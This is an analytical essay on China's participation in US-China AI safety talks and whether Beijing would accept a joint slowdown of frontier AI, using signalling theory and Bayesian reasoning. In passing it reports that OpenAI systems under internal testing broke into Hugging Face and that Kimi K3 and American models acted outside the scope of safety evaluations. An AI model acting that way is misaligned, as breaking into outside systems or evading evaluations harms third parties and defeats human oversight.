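# China's Part in AI Safety Talks and the Prospect of Slowing Frontier AI

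## What a slowdown would mean and when talk counts as evidence

The United States and China are the two leading builders of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China has taken part in international summits on the safety of these models and has signed some, but not all, of their declarations. In September 2026 it agreed to hold regular talks on the subject with the US government, but its conduct that month left it unclear whether it would also accept slower development.

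On 14 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to a call for a global slowdown from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, with an accusation of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep its export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Within two weeks Beijing had agreed to a government dialogue on AI risk, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (the SI Dialogue). Neither act settles whether Beijing wants a slowdown. It could have objected to the essay because of the chip restrictions, and it could have agreed to talk without wanting to slow down.

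American officials already act on the assumption that China won't pause. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Bessent is wrong about China, one of the main American arguments against slowing down no longer holds.

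A slowdown is a deliberate reduction, by one or more states, in how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. In 2026, staff at US laboratories began using a softer word, "pacing," for a coordinated, limited slowdown. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, but the letter did not define a mechanism, as the Center for American Progress notes. They were worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. Fortune (2026) traced much of the alarm to an incident in which systems that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

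The signatories turned to government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals. States face the same problem. Few people expect China to slow down by itself. The open question is whether it would join a slowdown that held the United States to the same terms and included some form of verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

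### Four kinds of restraint

Governments can agree to very different things in the name of AI safety, and the least demanding is an exchange of information. The SI Dialogue is an example. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". By November Bessent expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would not oblige either side to test its models.

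Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, takes place between governments. A Chinese Foreign Ministry director-general and officials from the US State Department and National Security Council chaired the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, scholars or former officials who do not speak for their governments. They can often endorse bolder language because none of them can commit a state to it.

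A government might go further and ban certain uses, such as using AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an ambitious promise of this type, in which the United States would commit never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They set aside the option of not building such systems at all, which they treat as a different strategy. The distinction matters for China too, because a state can fully comply with a ban on uses while training ever larger models.

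Mandatory safety tests before release come closer to the development process. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares them to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, though AI models, unlike cars, keep changing after release. One can favour such tests without favouring a slowdown. Singer wants Washington and Beijing to work on them together but sees no realistic prospect of a broad truce in their AI competition.

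That leaves limits on the rate or scale of training. Most proposals rely on controlling compute, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and the most dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes inspections of whole laboratories so that each country knows what research the other's developers are doing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that such limits would give developers the time they need at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will be safe, and that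 they need this time even if AI does most of the safety research.

Only a limit on training is itself a slowdown. A government can sincerely worry about AI and still accept no restraint, or regulate AI heavily while pushing for the fastest possible progress. Concern about risk, willingness to manage risk and willingness to slow down are different attitudes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

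Whether a commitment is binding is separate from whether it would slow frontier AI. A binding commitment is an obligation in law or treaty with a stated consequence for breaching it, which a declaration or voluntary pledge lacks. A voluntary cap on training would slow development a great deal for as long as the signatories kept to it, while a binding duty to report AI accidents would not slow it at all.

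### How tests can slow development

Whether mandatory tests slow AI development depends on how legislators write the rule. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and a regulator requires two months of testing before each release. If the company may train its next model while the regulator tests the last one, each model comes out two months later, but the company still releases two a year and capability grows as fast as before. If it may not start training the next model until the last one passes, the cycle grows to eight months and the company averages one and a half models a year.

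A late release also slows development by delaying the revenue that pays for the next round of chips. Use inside the company may matter more, because AI companies increasingly use their best models to help build the successors. A rule would have to cover this internal use, as well as public release, to affect the research directly.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses one approach to what follows a failed test: if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before going on. Karnofsky offers such commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing technology unnecessarily. They may cause little delay where the safeguards already exist, but where nobody yet knows how to build them, the same commitment becomes a halt of unknown length. A government could therefore accept a slowdown without calling it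 one, or sign a rule that sounds strict but never constrains developers.

Recent US measures are examples of a milder slowdown. In 2026 the US government applied export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress counts testing and restrictions like these among the ways a country already paces frontier AI. That seems generous, because taking a model off the market for a few weeks delays customers but may not delay the next training run. Likewise, a Chinese testing rule would affect the pace of development only if a failed test stopped something, and the effect would be much greater if the rule covered models that a company uses in-house.

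### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments have many reasons besides sincerity to profess restraint. Scholars of international relations call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making them, so they give little evidence of commitment. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. Cheap talk can be true, but a sincere government and an insincere one would say the same thing, so a listener cannot tell them apart by their statements alone.

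A costly signal is an act that a government is unlikely to take unless it means what it says, because the act is expensive or hard to undo. The idea's usual form comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to be believed. A leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish the leader for breaking, or sink costs, by paying up front for something like mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with clearing up an old confusion between commitments and signals. A commitment changes what a government will find worth doing later, while a signal reveals what it already wants.

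The idea reached AI policy in 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report adds two mechanisms to Fearon's two. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical Chinese acts of each type.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | Examples in AI from CSET | A Chinese act that would bear on a slowdown |
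|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies | Xi Jinping announces a numerical cap on training |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities | Beijing closes a large training cluster |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Long-term verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Beijing pays for regular inspections of its data centres |
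| Reducible costs | Now, with a chance to earn some back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Beijing places money in escrow and recovers it by keeping a cap |

The table lists public policy statements as a way to tie hands, although a speech is also the obvious example of cheap talk. A statement ties the speaker's hands only if others could detect a breach and punish it. A breach would be clear if the promise were to train no model above a stated size before a stated date, but a promise that AI will stay under human control is so general that hardly any conduct would plainly break it. Chinese leaders also face no competitive elections and control the domestic press, which probably weakens the domestic punishment that Fearon had in mind, though a breach would still damage their reputation abroad.

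Expense alone does not make a signal informative either. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model from threats to promises of restraint and find that sunk costs are poor signals of restraint, because a state with aggressive plans has as much reason as a peaceful one to appear restrained, often more, and will spend as much to do so. Similarly, a large Chinese AI testing centre would be expensive, but a government set on racing ahead might build one anyway to get more reliable products. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the underlying problem fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act behind it. A published safety plan is easy to fake, while shutting down a training cluster is harder to fake, at least if outsiders can confirm that the chips have not been moved elsewhere.

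Patell and Guest also point out that promises can weaken over time. A penalty large enough to deter a state today may be too small once AI has made the gain from breaking its word much larger, and intentions can change, as can the people who hold them. They are writing about an American promise on the use of AI, but both points also apply to a Chinese promise about training. For the same reasons, they do not dismiss diplomacy. Repeated contact gives noisy evidence about what a government wants, which is better than none, and gives states channels for negotiating steps that require greater sacrifice. So the SI Dialogue could help a later slowdown even though it is weak evidence that Beijing wants one.

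### How far a signal should move a belief

A small calculation shows how weak "weak" is. All the numbers in it are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Take an observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a joint slowdown. A Chinese leader then gives a speech on AI safety. Suppose that a government willing to slow down would give such a speech 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 80% of the time, since the speech costs nothing and pleases foreign audiences. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

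(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%.

The speech has moved the observer by about three percentage points. Now suppose that Beijing does something expensive, which a willing government would do 50% of the time and an unwilling one only 10% of the time:

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 68%.

The act is stronger evidence than the speech, even though a willing government is less likely to perform it (50%, against 90% for the speech). The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a willing government is to do something compared with an unwilling one. That ratio is 9 to 8 for the speech and 5 to 1 for the act. On these figures, it would take fourteen speeches to match one such act if each speech were independent evidence. Speeches by officials of one government are not independent, because the officials repeat an agreed line.

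Xi's remarks to Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 fit the pattern. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Those words would probably have been easy for any Chinese government to say, whether or not it was willing to slow frontier AI.

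Hostile statements should be weighed the same way. If a willing government would have answered Amodei's essay with a rebuke 60% of the time, given what the essay asked for on chips, and an unwilling one 80% of the time, the "fearmongering" reply lowers the observer's estimate that the government is willing from 30% to about 24%. That drop is real, but far too small to treat the reply as a refusal.

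Inaction is also evidence. If a government never takes the step that requires real sacrifice, the same figures lower the estimate to about 19% rather than zero, because they assume that half of willing governments would also hold back. Beijing might, for example, be waiting for Washington to move first. The evidence on China runs roughly from the signals that require the least sacrifice to those that require the most, starting with what its leaders say and ending with what the country would lose in a slowdown and what limits it has accepted on its weapons.

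## Four explanations of why China takes part

The calculation above used two possible Chinese governments, one willing to slow down and one not. People who follow Chinese policy mostly argue about what Beijing wants from the summits and the talks. It may fear advanced AI enough to join a halt. It may want American chips and time to catch up. It may want to prevent accidents and terrorism while developing AI as fast as before. Or it may want to help write the rules so that other countries can't use them to hold China back. Each view leads to different advice for Washington and a different forecast of what Beijing will do once an agreement requires it to give something up.

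### Real concern that could support a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff proposed the US-China coalition to restrict AI training, is the best-known source of the hopeful view. On this view, AI far more capable than people would threaten Chinese and Americans alike if its makers lost control of it, and Chinese leaders have begun to recognise the danger. A government that thinks a race could end in its own destruction would rather see everyone stop than try to win. China would therefore join a halt if the United States did the same and each could check on the other.

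MIRI's evidence mostly concerns what Chinese leaders recognise. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which updates a version issued in April, is a three-page list of statements by Chinese officials and scholars, opening with Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. MIRI claims that the statements show a "willingness to engage" on global governance and a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The quotations support these modest claims.

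MIRI does not claim that the Chinese government has offered to halt or slow development, and none of the official statements in the memo contains such an offer. The closest is a 2023 remark by China's ambassador to the United Nations that mankind should be able to press a stop button at critical moments. He was asking for the ability to stop, without committing China to use it. The memo mentions one call for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, but the signatory it names is Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who does not speak for the government.

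MIRI's ultimate goal also goes far beyond anything in those speeches. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a plan in two stages. Countries would first build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity, which the paper calls an off switch. They might then use it to impose a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers had good grounds to think that work could resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. A Chinese official who agreed with everything in Xi's speech could still reject this plan.

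The case therefore depends heavily on incentives, which AI Frontiers sets out without relying on Chinese speeches. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems would rapidly improve their own successors. States would then have reason to sabotage each other's projects and deploy powerful systems early, at the risk of war or loss of control. If the United States slowed development and offered reciprocal audits, China would have a strong incentive to accept. The argument's weak point is that Beijing has to believe an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. Graylin argues similarly in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He says the belief that China would race on if America slowed down is one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries.

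The hopeful view supports making China an offer. The Center for American Progress (2026) wanted Bessent to use the talks planned for September to share worries about loss of control and begin explicitly discussing ways to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought that not testing the opening would be more foolish than testing it. If this view is right, Beijing would respond to an offer of equal, inspected limits by negotiating over the limits themselves, and would keep working on safety even if it got no chips in return.

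Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept an American offer to slow down, because Washington hasn't made one. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Beijing hasn't made an offer either, though a government that feared for its survival might be expected to. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported in July, as American lab employees were petitioning for a slower pace, that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. This counts against the strong form of the hopeful view, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the leading country tends to assume a trick when the country in second place proposes a freeze.

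### Access to chips and time to catch up

Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon, which could devastate both countries, and that only cooperation can deal with this threat in the long run. But he thinks the Chinese government worries much more about falling further behind. He put China eight months behind the United States, a gap he says Beijing believes it can close. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls their greatest constraint. More chips would help China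 catch up, which a limit on capabilities would make harder, so he argues that Beijing comes to safety talks to get chips. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about the controls. He also expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts, and thinks such a limit would be impossible to verify.

He concludes that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. He considers three ways Washington could try to change those conditions.

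1. It could loosen export controls and let China catch up, then hope that China honours its promises and does not turn its new models against the United States.
2. It could tighten export controls to widen the American lead, while holding a dialogue that covers only safety and leaves the controls off the agenda. McGuire calls this "maximum pressure".
3. It could keep its present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

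McGuire prefers maximum pressure partly because he regards the alternatives as gambles, one on China's goodwill and the other on a disaster of the right size. He also thinks Beijing could accept restraint, but only from a position of weakness. In his view, if China were far behind and saw American AI as a profound danger to its security, it would welcome a negotiation that put even modest limits on American models, though it would have little say over the terms. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the superior American models to enable the United States to detect cheating and retaliate.

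McGuire believes there is plenty of room to tighten US export controls. Chinese firms still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle more through third countries and use American technology to make their own. He expected China to produce only about 2% of the AI computing power of US firms in 2026, and estimated that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

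He gives no timetable for this, and a lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month. Suppose American progress continues at a steady rate. If Chinese progress stopped completely, an eight-month lead would take ten months to reach eighteen and sixteen months to reach twenty-four. If the controls halved the Chinese rate, which would be a remarkable result, reaching those leads would take twenty and thirty-two months. The United States would have to keep developing at full speed throughout, or the lead would stop growing. Maximum pressure therefore postpones any joint slowdown by between ten months and almost three years. That delay would be hard to accept for people who want a slowdown because they think the worst dangers are close, though it may be tolerable to someone who thinks they are far off.

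The plan also requires an American government with a two-year lead to agree to limit its own models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a participant in unofficial US-China talks, describes a common Chinese suspicion that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. If this is right, Washington would lose interest in McGuire's bargain just when Beijing became ready to accept it. A Chinese government that expected this would have strong reason to resist the pressure.

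Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that more pressure would backfire. In remarks published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where she is deputy director, she argues that Chinese developers would stop trying to catch up with American closed models and enter a different contest that Washington fears more. Confidence within China has also grown since McGuire wrote. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as reinforcing a perception that China is no longer merely catching up. By McGuire's reasoning, this growing confidence makes Beijing less likely to accept limits soon.

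Chinese complaints about chips are weaker evidence of bad faith than McGuire suggests. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like to Beijing if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier computing power. A government that cared about both chips and safety would complain about the controls, just as one that cared only about chips would.

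Some American commentators hold a harsher version, in which Beijing's real aim is to slow America down. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* points to Chinese state media stories that blame data centres for rising US electricity prices, and to two Chinese academics who appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss existential risk. If that were Beijing's main aim, it should have welcomed American calls for a slowdown. It had a good opportunity to do so in September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called on AI companies to slow frontier development. The Foreign Ministry could have praised the proposed slowdown and condemned the chip controls separately. Instead it rebuked Amodei, which is mild evidence against the harsher version.

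McGuire predicts that Beijing will keep bringing up export controls and refuse meaningful limits while the gap is small, then give way if the gap becomes large. The November meeting between Trump and Xi fits this only in part. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, so Beijing was still talking without having obtained the relief that McGuire says it came for. But Beijing loses very little by continuing to talk, and it might still get that relief.

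### Managing shared risks without limiting pace

Many people who work on US-China dialogue expect much less than MIRI does and are less suspicious than McGuire. They reason that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, or an AI agent loose in a power grid, would hurt both countries whichever was ahead, and that neither country can prevent this alone. In their view, rivals can agree on precautions without much trust because precautions don't change who leads, but a limit on development would, so it would need far more trust than exists.

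MIRI's list of promising signals includes Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, because she has called for cooperation on existential risks. But her 2026 proposals don't include any limit on training. In May she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and urged work on narrow issues where interests overlap, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao sees politics as a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has never publicly set out an agenda for them.

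To counter terrorists and criminals, Xiao proposes measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents, agreed categories of protected infrastructure, and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. To address AI malfunctions, she wants the two sides to compare evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release, report incidents, and set up a technical working group that meets regularly. Child protection and employment may be the easiest subjects because they are the least politically sensitive. She would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because a government could mistake the other side's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

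Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the existing US-China understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, he proposes extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and seeks red lines that both sides could accept. Like Xiao, he would restrict what governments do with AI without limiting how fast it advances.

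Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, goes further and argues that a grand bargain would be undesirable as well as unrealistic. He also rejects "chips for safety", in which the US would relax export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. He sees more room for narrow talks than in 2024 because China has invested in safety research since then. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, but withhold details that could make a model more dangerous, such as specialised biological knowledge.

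Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, advises keeping expectations low but not at zero. He notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, like American models, acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026. He argues that channels built now could become the basis for more serious coordination when the dangers are harder to ignore. His approach leaves room for more than the narrow agreement that Singer wants for its own sake.

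"Unrealistic" can mean that Beijing doesn't want something or that the two governments couldn't currently agree on it. Xiao's reasons, which are mistrust, sanctions and the lack of an agenda, support the second meaning. They don't imply that China would reject a joint slowdown if Washington seriously proposed one. A scholar at a leading Beijing university also has little to gain from proposing a cap on training that her government hasn't endorsed, so her silence about pace is poor evidence of what limits Beijing would accept.

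On this view, Beijing will agree to incident channels, exchanges on testing and statements about human control, but will avoid discussing limits on training. The record so far fits well. The Straits Times reported in November that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents. Later that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). McGuire had expected the two countries to give up AI's military advantages only in nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but keeping a human involved doesn't mean giving up those advantages, so he was not clearly wrong.

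Still, this success is only weak evidence for the explanation. Incident channels and broad principles commit China to so little that Beijing would probably accept them whatever its motives. The useful part of the forecast is that Beijing would refuse to discuss limits on training, and Washington has not tested that.

### A say in the rules and a right to develop

Chinese officials describe China's participation largely in terms of fairness. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, as saying that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that in July Xi called for a global effort on AI development and governance and objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns. He also warned that unequal access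 to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran. He later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

These statements rest on an argument about power. Whoever writes the safety rules helps decide who may build what. If Washington writes them, they will suit American companies, and a rule against "dangerous" models may in practice be a rule against Chinese ones. Most developing countries have no frontier laboratory and little influence over the rules. On this argument, China should take part wherever governments make rules, speak for those countries, and prefer the United Nations to a private arrangement with the United States. Critics see the same conduct as a bid for dominance, though both readings lead to much the same forecast. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (China's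 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV putting the charge of seeking dominance to the ministry.

Chinese writers can point to American texts that justify their suspicion. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacks a policy paper in which Anthropic set out two futures for 2028. By the newspaper's account, Anthropic preferred the one in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates rule-making. McGuire's plan aims for nearly the same lead. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that Americans who talk about slowing AI for safety mean slowing Chinese AI.

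The Chinese reply is that America should restrain itself first. According to Geopolitechs, the reasoning in unofficial meetings is that American companies build the most advanced models, so if Washington is truly worried about frontier risk, it should begin by governing them instead of racing ahead. Some Chinese experts also ask why America should lead the discussion when China already has rules that involve several agencies and cover much of the industry, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, said the United States would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks could take place, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

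American experts answer that the United States regulates AI even without a single federal law, because California has its own frontier AI law and federal consumer protection and cybersecurity rules already apply. This reply is accurate but incomplete, since those rules wouldn't necessarily stop an American company from racing ahead.

The "America first" demand seems fair, but it also suits a country trying to catch up. Geopolitechs itself observes that Chinese models would close the gap faster if Washington required reviews before release and Beijing did not. A government that sincerely wanted equal restraint and one that wanted only a head start would both tell America to go first. They would differ in what they did next, which Chinese commentators usually leave out. Beijing could make the demand much more informative by naming the limits it would adopt in return.

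Chinese analysts also raise obstacles that would remain even if Washington changed its tone. Some fear that joint evaluations could become a cover for gathering intelligence on Chinese companies, and would consider inspection of a model's weights and code unacceptable. Others doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election. Analysts also disagree about the forum. Cai accepts work with Washington on high-risk issues but insists on reciprocity and a place for developing countries, and warns against a closed club of technological powers. By contrast, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued in May that only China and the United States can push the world towards an effective system. AI Safety in China summarises both positions.

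People who hold this view advise Washington to bind its own laboratories first, accept the same audits it asks of others, and bring more countries into the process. On a slowdown, they would expect Beijing to reject any freeze that preserved America's lead, and to be more open to limits that applied to the leading country first and came through the United Nations.

### How the motives combine

China may have more than one motive, since the parts of the state that have spoken on AI raise different concerns. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of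 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), the job of its AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, includes promoting Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative abroad. The security ministry plausibly cares most about shared dangers, the commerce ministry about access, and the diplomats about influence. But this is an inference from a handful of statements, and all three answer to the same party leadership.

Well-connected individuals also matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to years of effort by a group of policy entrepreneurs. They include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and cabinet adviser Xue Lan. Yao has warned publicly of existential risk. People like him may be sincerely alarmed while the ministries they advise have other goals.

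The same fear can lead to both caution and haste. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, Chinese worry about the country's cyber defences came with a new urgency to build comparable offensive tools, according to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access. Chinese concern about AI therefore does not necessarily imply support for a slowdown, since officials may fear American AI more than AI itself.

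Mixed motives can also make small agreements easier. Another ChinaFile contributor concedes that Beijing may use talks as cover for complaints about export controls, but still sees a chance of agreement on screening synthetic DNA. A Chinese delegation could sincerely raise those complaints and agree to screening in the same week.

The four explanations predict different responses from Beijing only when an offer serves one motive at the expense of another, so how much Beijing's answer reveals depends on the offer's design. Suppose Washington proposed a cap on training at a level that only American companies had reached. The cap would stop the Americans at once and leave the Chinese free to catch up to that level. Beijing could accept out of fear, ambition, prudence or a sense of fairness, so its acceptance would reveal little about its motives. A cap that stopped both countries immediately,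 with the United States still ahead, would be a far better test. The table shows what each explanation predicts in that case and in three others.

| If Washington... | Real concern | Access and time | Shared-risk management | Influence over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offers a cap that stops both sides at once, with inspections | Beijing negotiates over the cap | Beijing refuses while it thinks it can catch up | Beijing steers talks back to testing and incidents | Beijing objects to freezing America's lead |
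| refuses all relief on chips | Safety work continues | Beijing loses interest in the talks | Narrow work continues, unless new sanctions precede a meeting | Beijing takes its complaint to the UN and developing countries |
| builds a two-year lead | Beijing remains open to a halt | Beijing becomes willing to accept limits | Beijing still prefers narrow measures | Beijing resists American rules more strongly |
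| limits its own laboratories first | Beijing adopts similar limits | Beijing uses the time to catch up | Beijing shares testing methods and keeps its pace | Beijing welcomes the step and seeks common rules through the UN |

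## What Chinese leaders and ministries have said about risk and pace

Chinese officials have warned publicly since at least 2023 that AI could escape human control, and Xi Jinping did so himself in July 2026. They have proposed monitoring, testing, new laws and a larger role for the United Nations. In major statements up to September 2026, they have neither proposed nor rejected slower development.

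### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse". In a better-known remark, he said countries should strengthen the "detection and evaluation" of AI throughout its life cycle, so that mankind could press the stop button at critical moments. According to MIRI, which quotes the speech in its memo of promising signals, he also asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to them, and for a guarantee that machines would not kill autonomously. A country would need some way of stopping AI to keep a promise to halt it, so Zhang's button would be useful in a slowdown, but a country that meant to develop AI quickly would want one too.

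That October the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed. The passages that MIRI quotes recommend developing technology for governing AI and using AI to prevent AI risks. They also support talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Such an institution might one day set limits on training, but the ministry did not ask for any.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to the question of pace at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. He proposed that all countries discuss "robust rules" at the UN, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a Pandora's box. He didn't say whether the rules should limit how fast anyone develops AI, or which conduct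 he found reckless. As a Chinese official, he could easily have meant American chip restrictions as well as hurried training.

China's next major text was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The plan, as published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as a driving force of industrial transformation and "an international public good that benefits mankind". Governments usually try to supply more of a public good, so a plan to limit AI would be unlikely to open this way. MIRI notes that the plan also renewed a call for a widely recognised framework for AI safety. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the party's top leadership, asked for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", but did not ask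 for AI development to slow down.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote at the same annual conference on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes four recommendations, starting with development. Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth and a "rare, historic opportunity" that countries should seize by encouraging open-source work and collaboration. He wanted AI to help upgrade old industries and prepare new ones.

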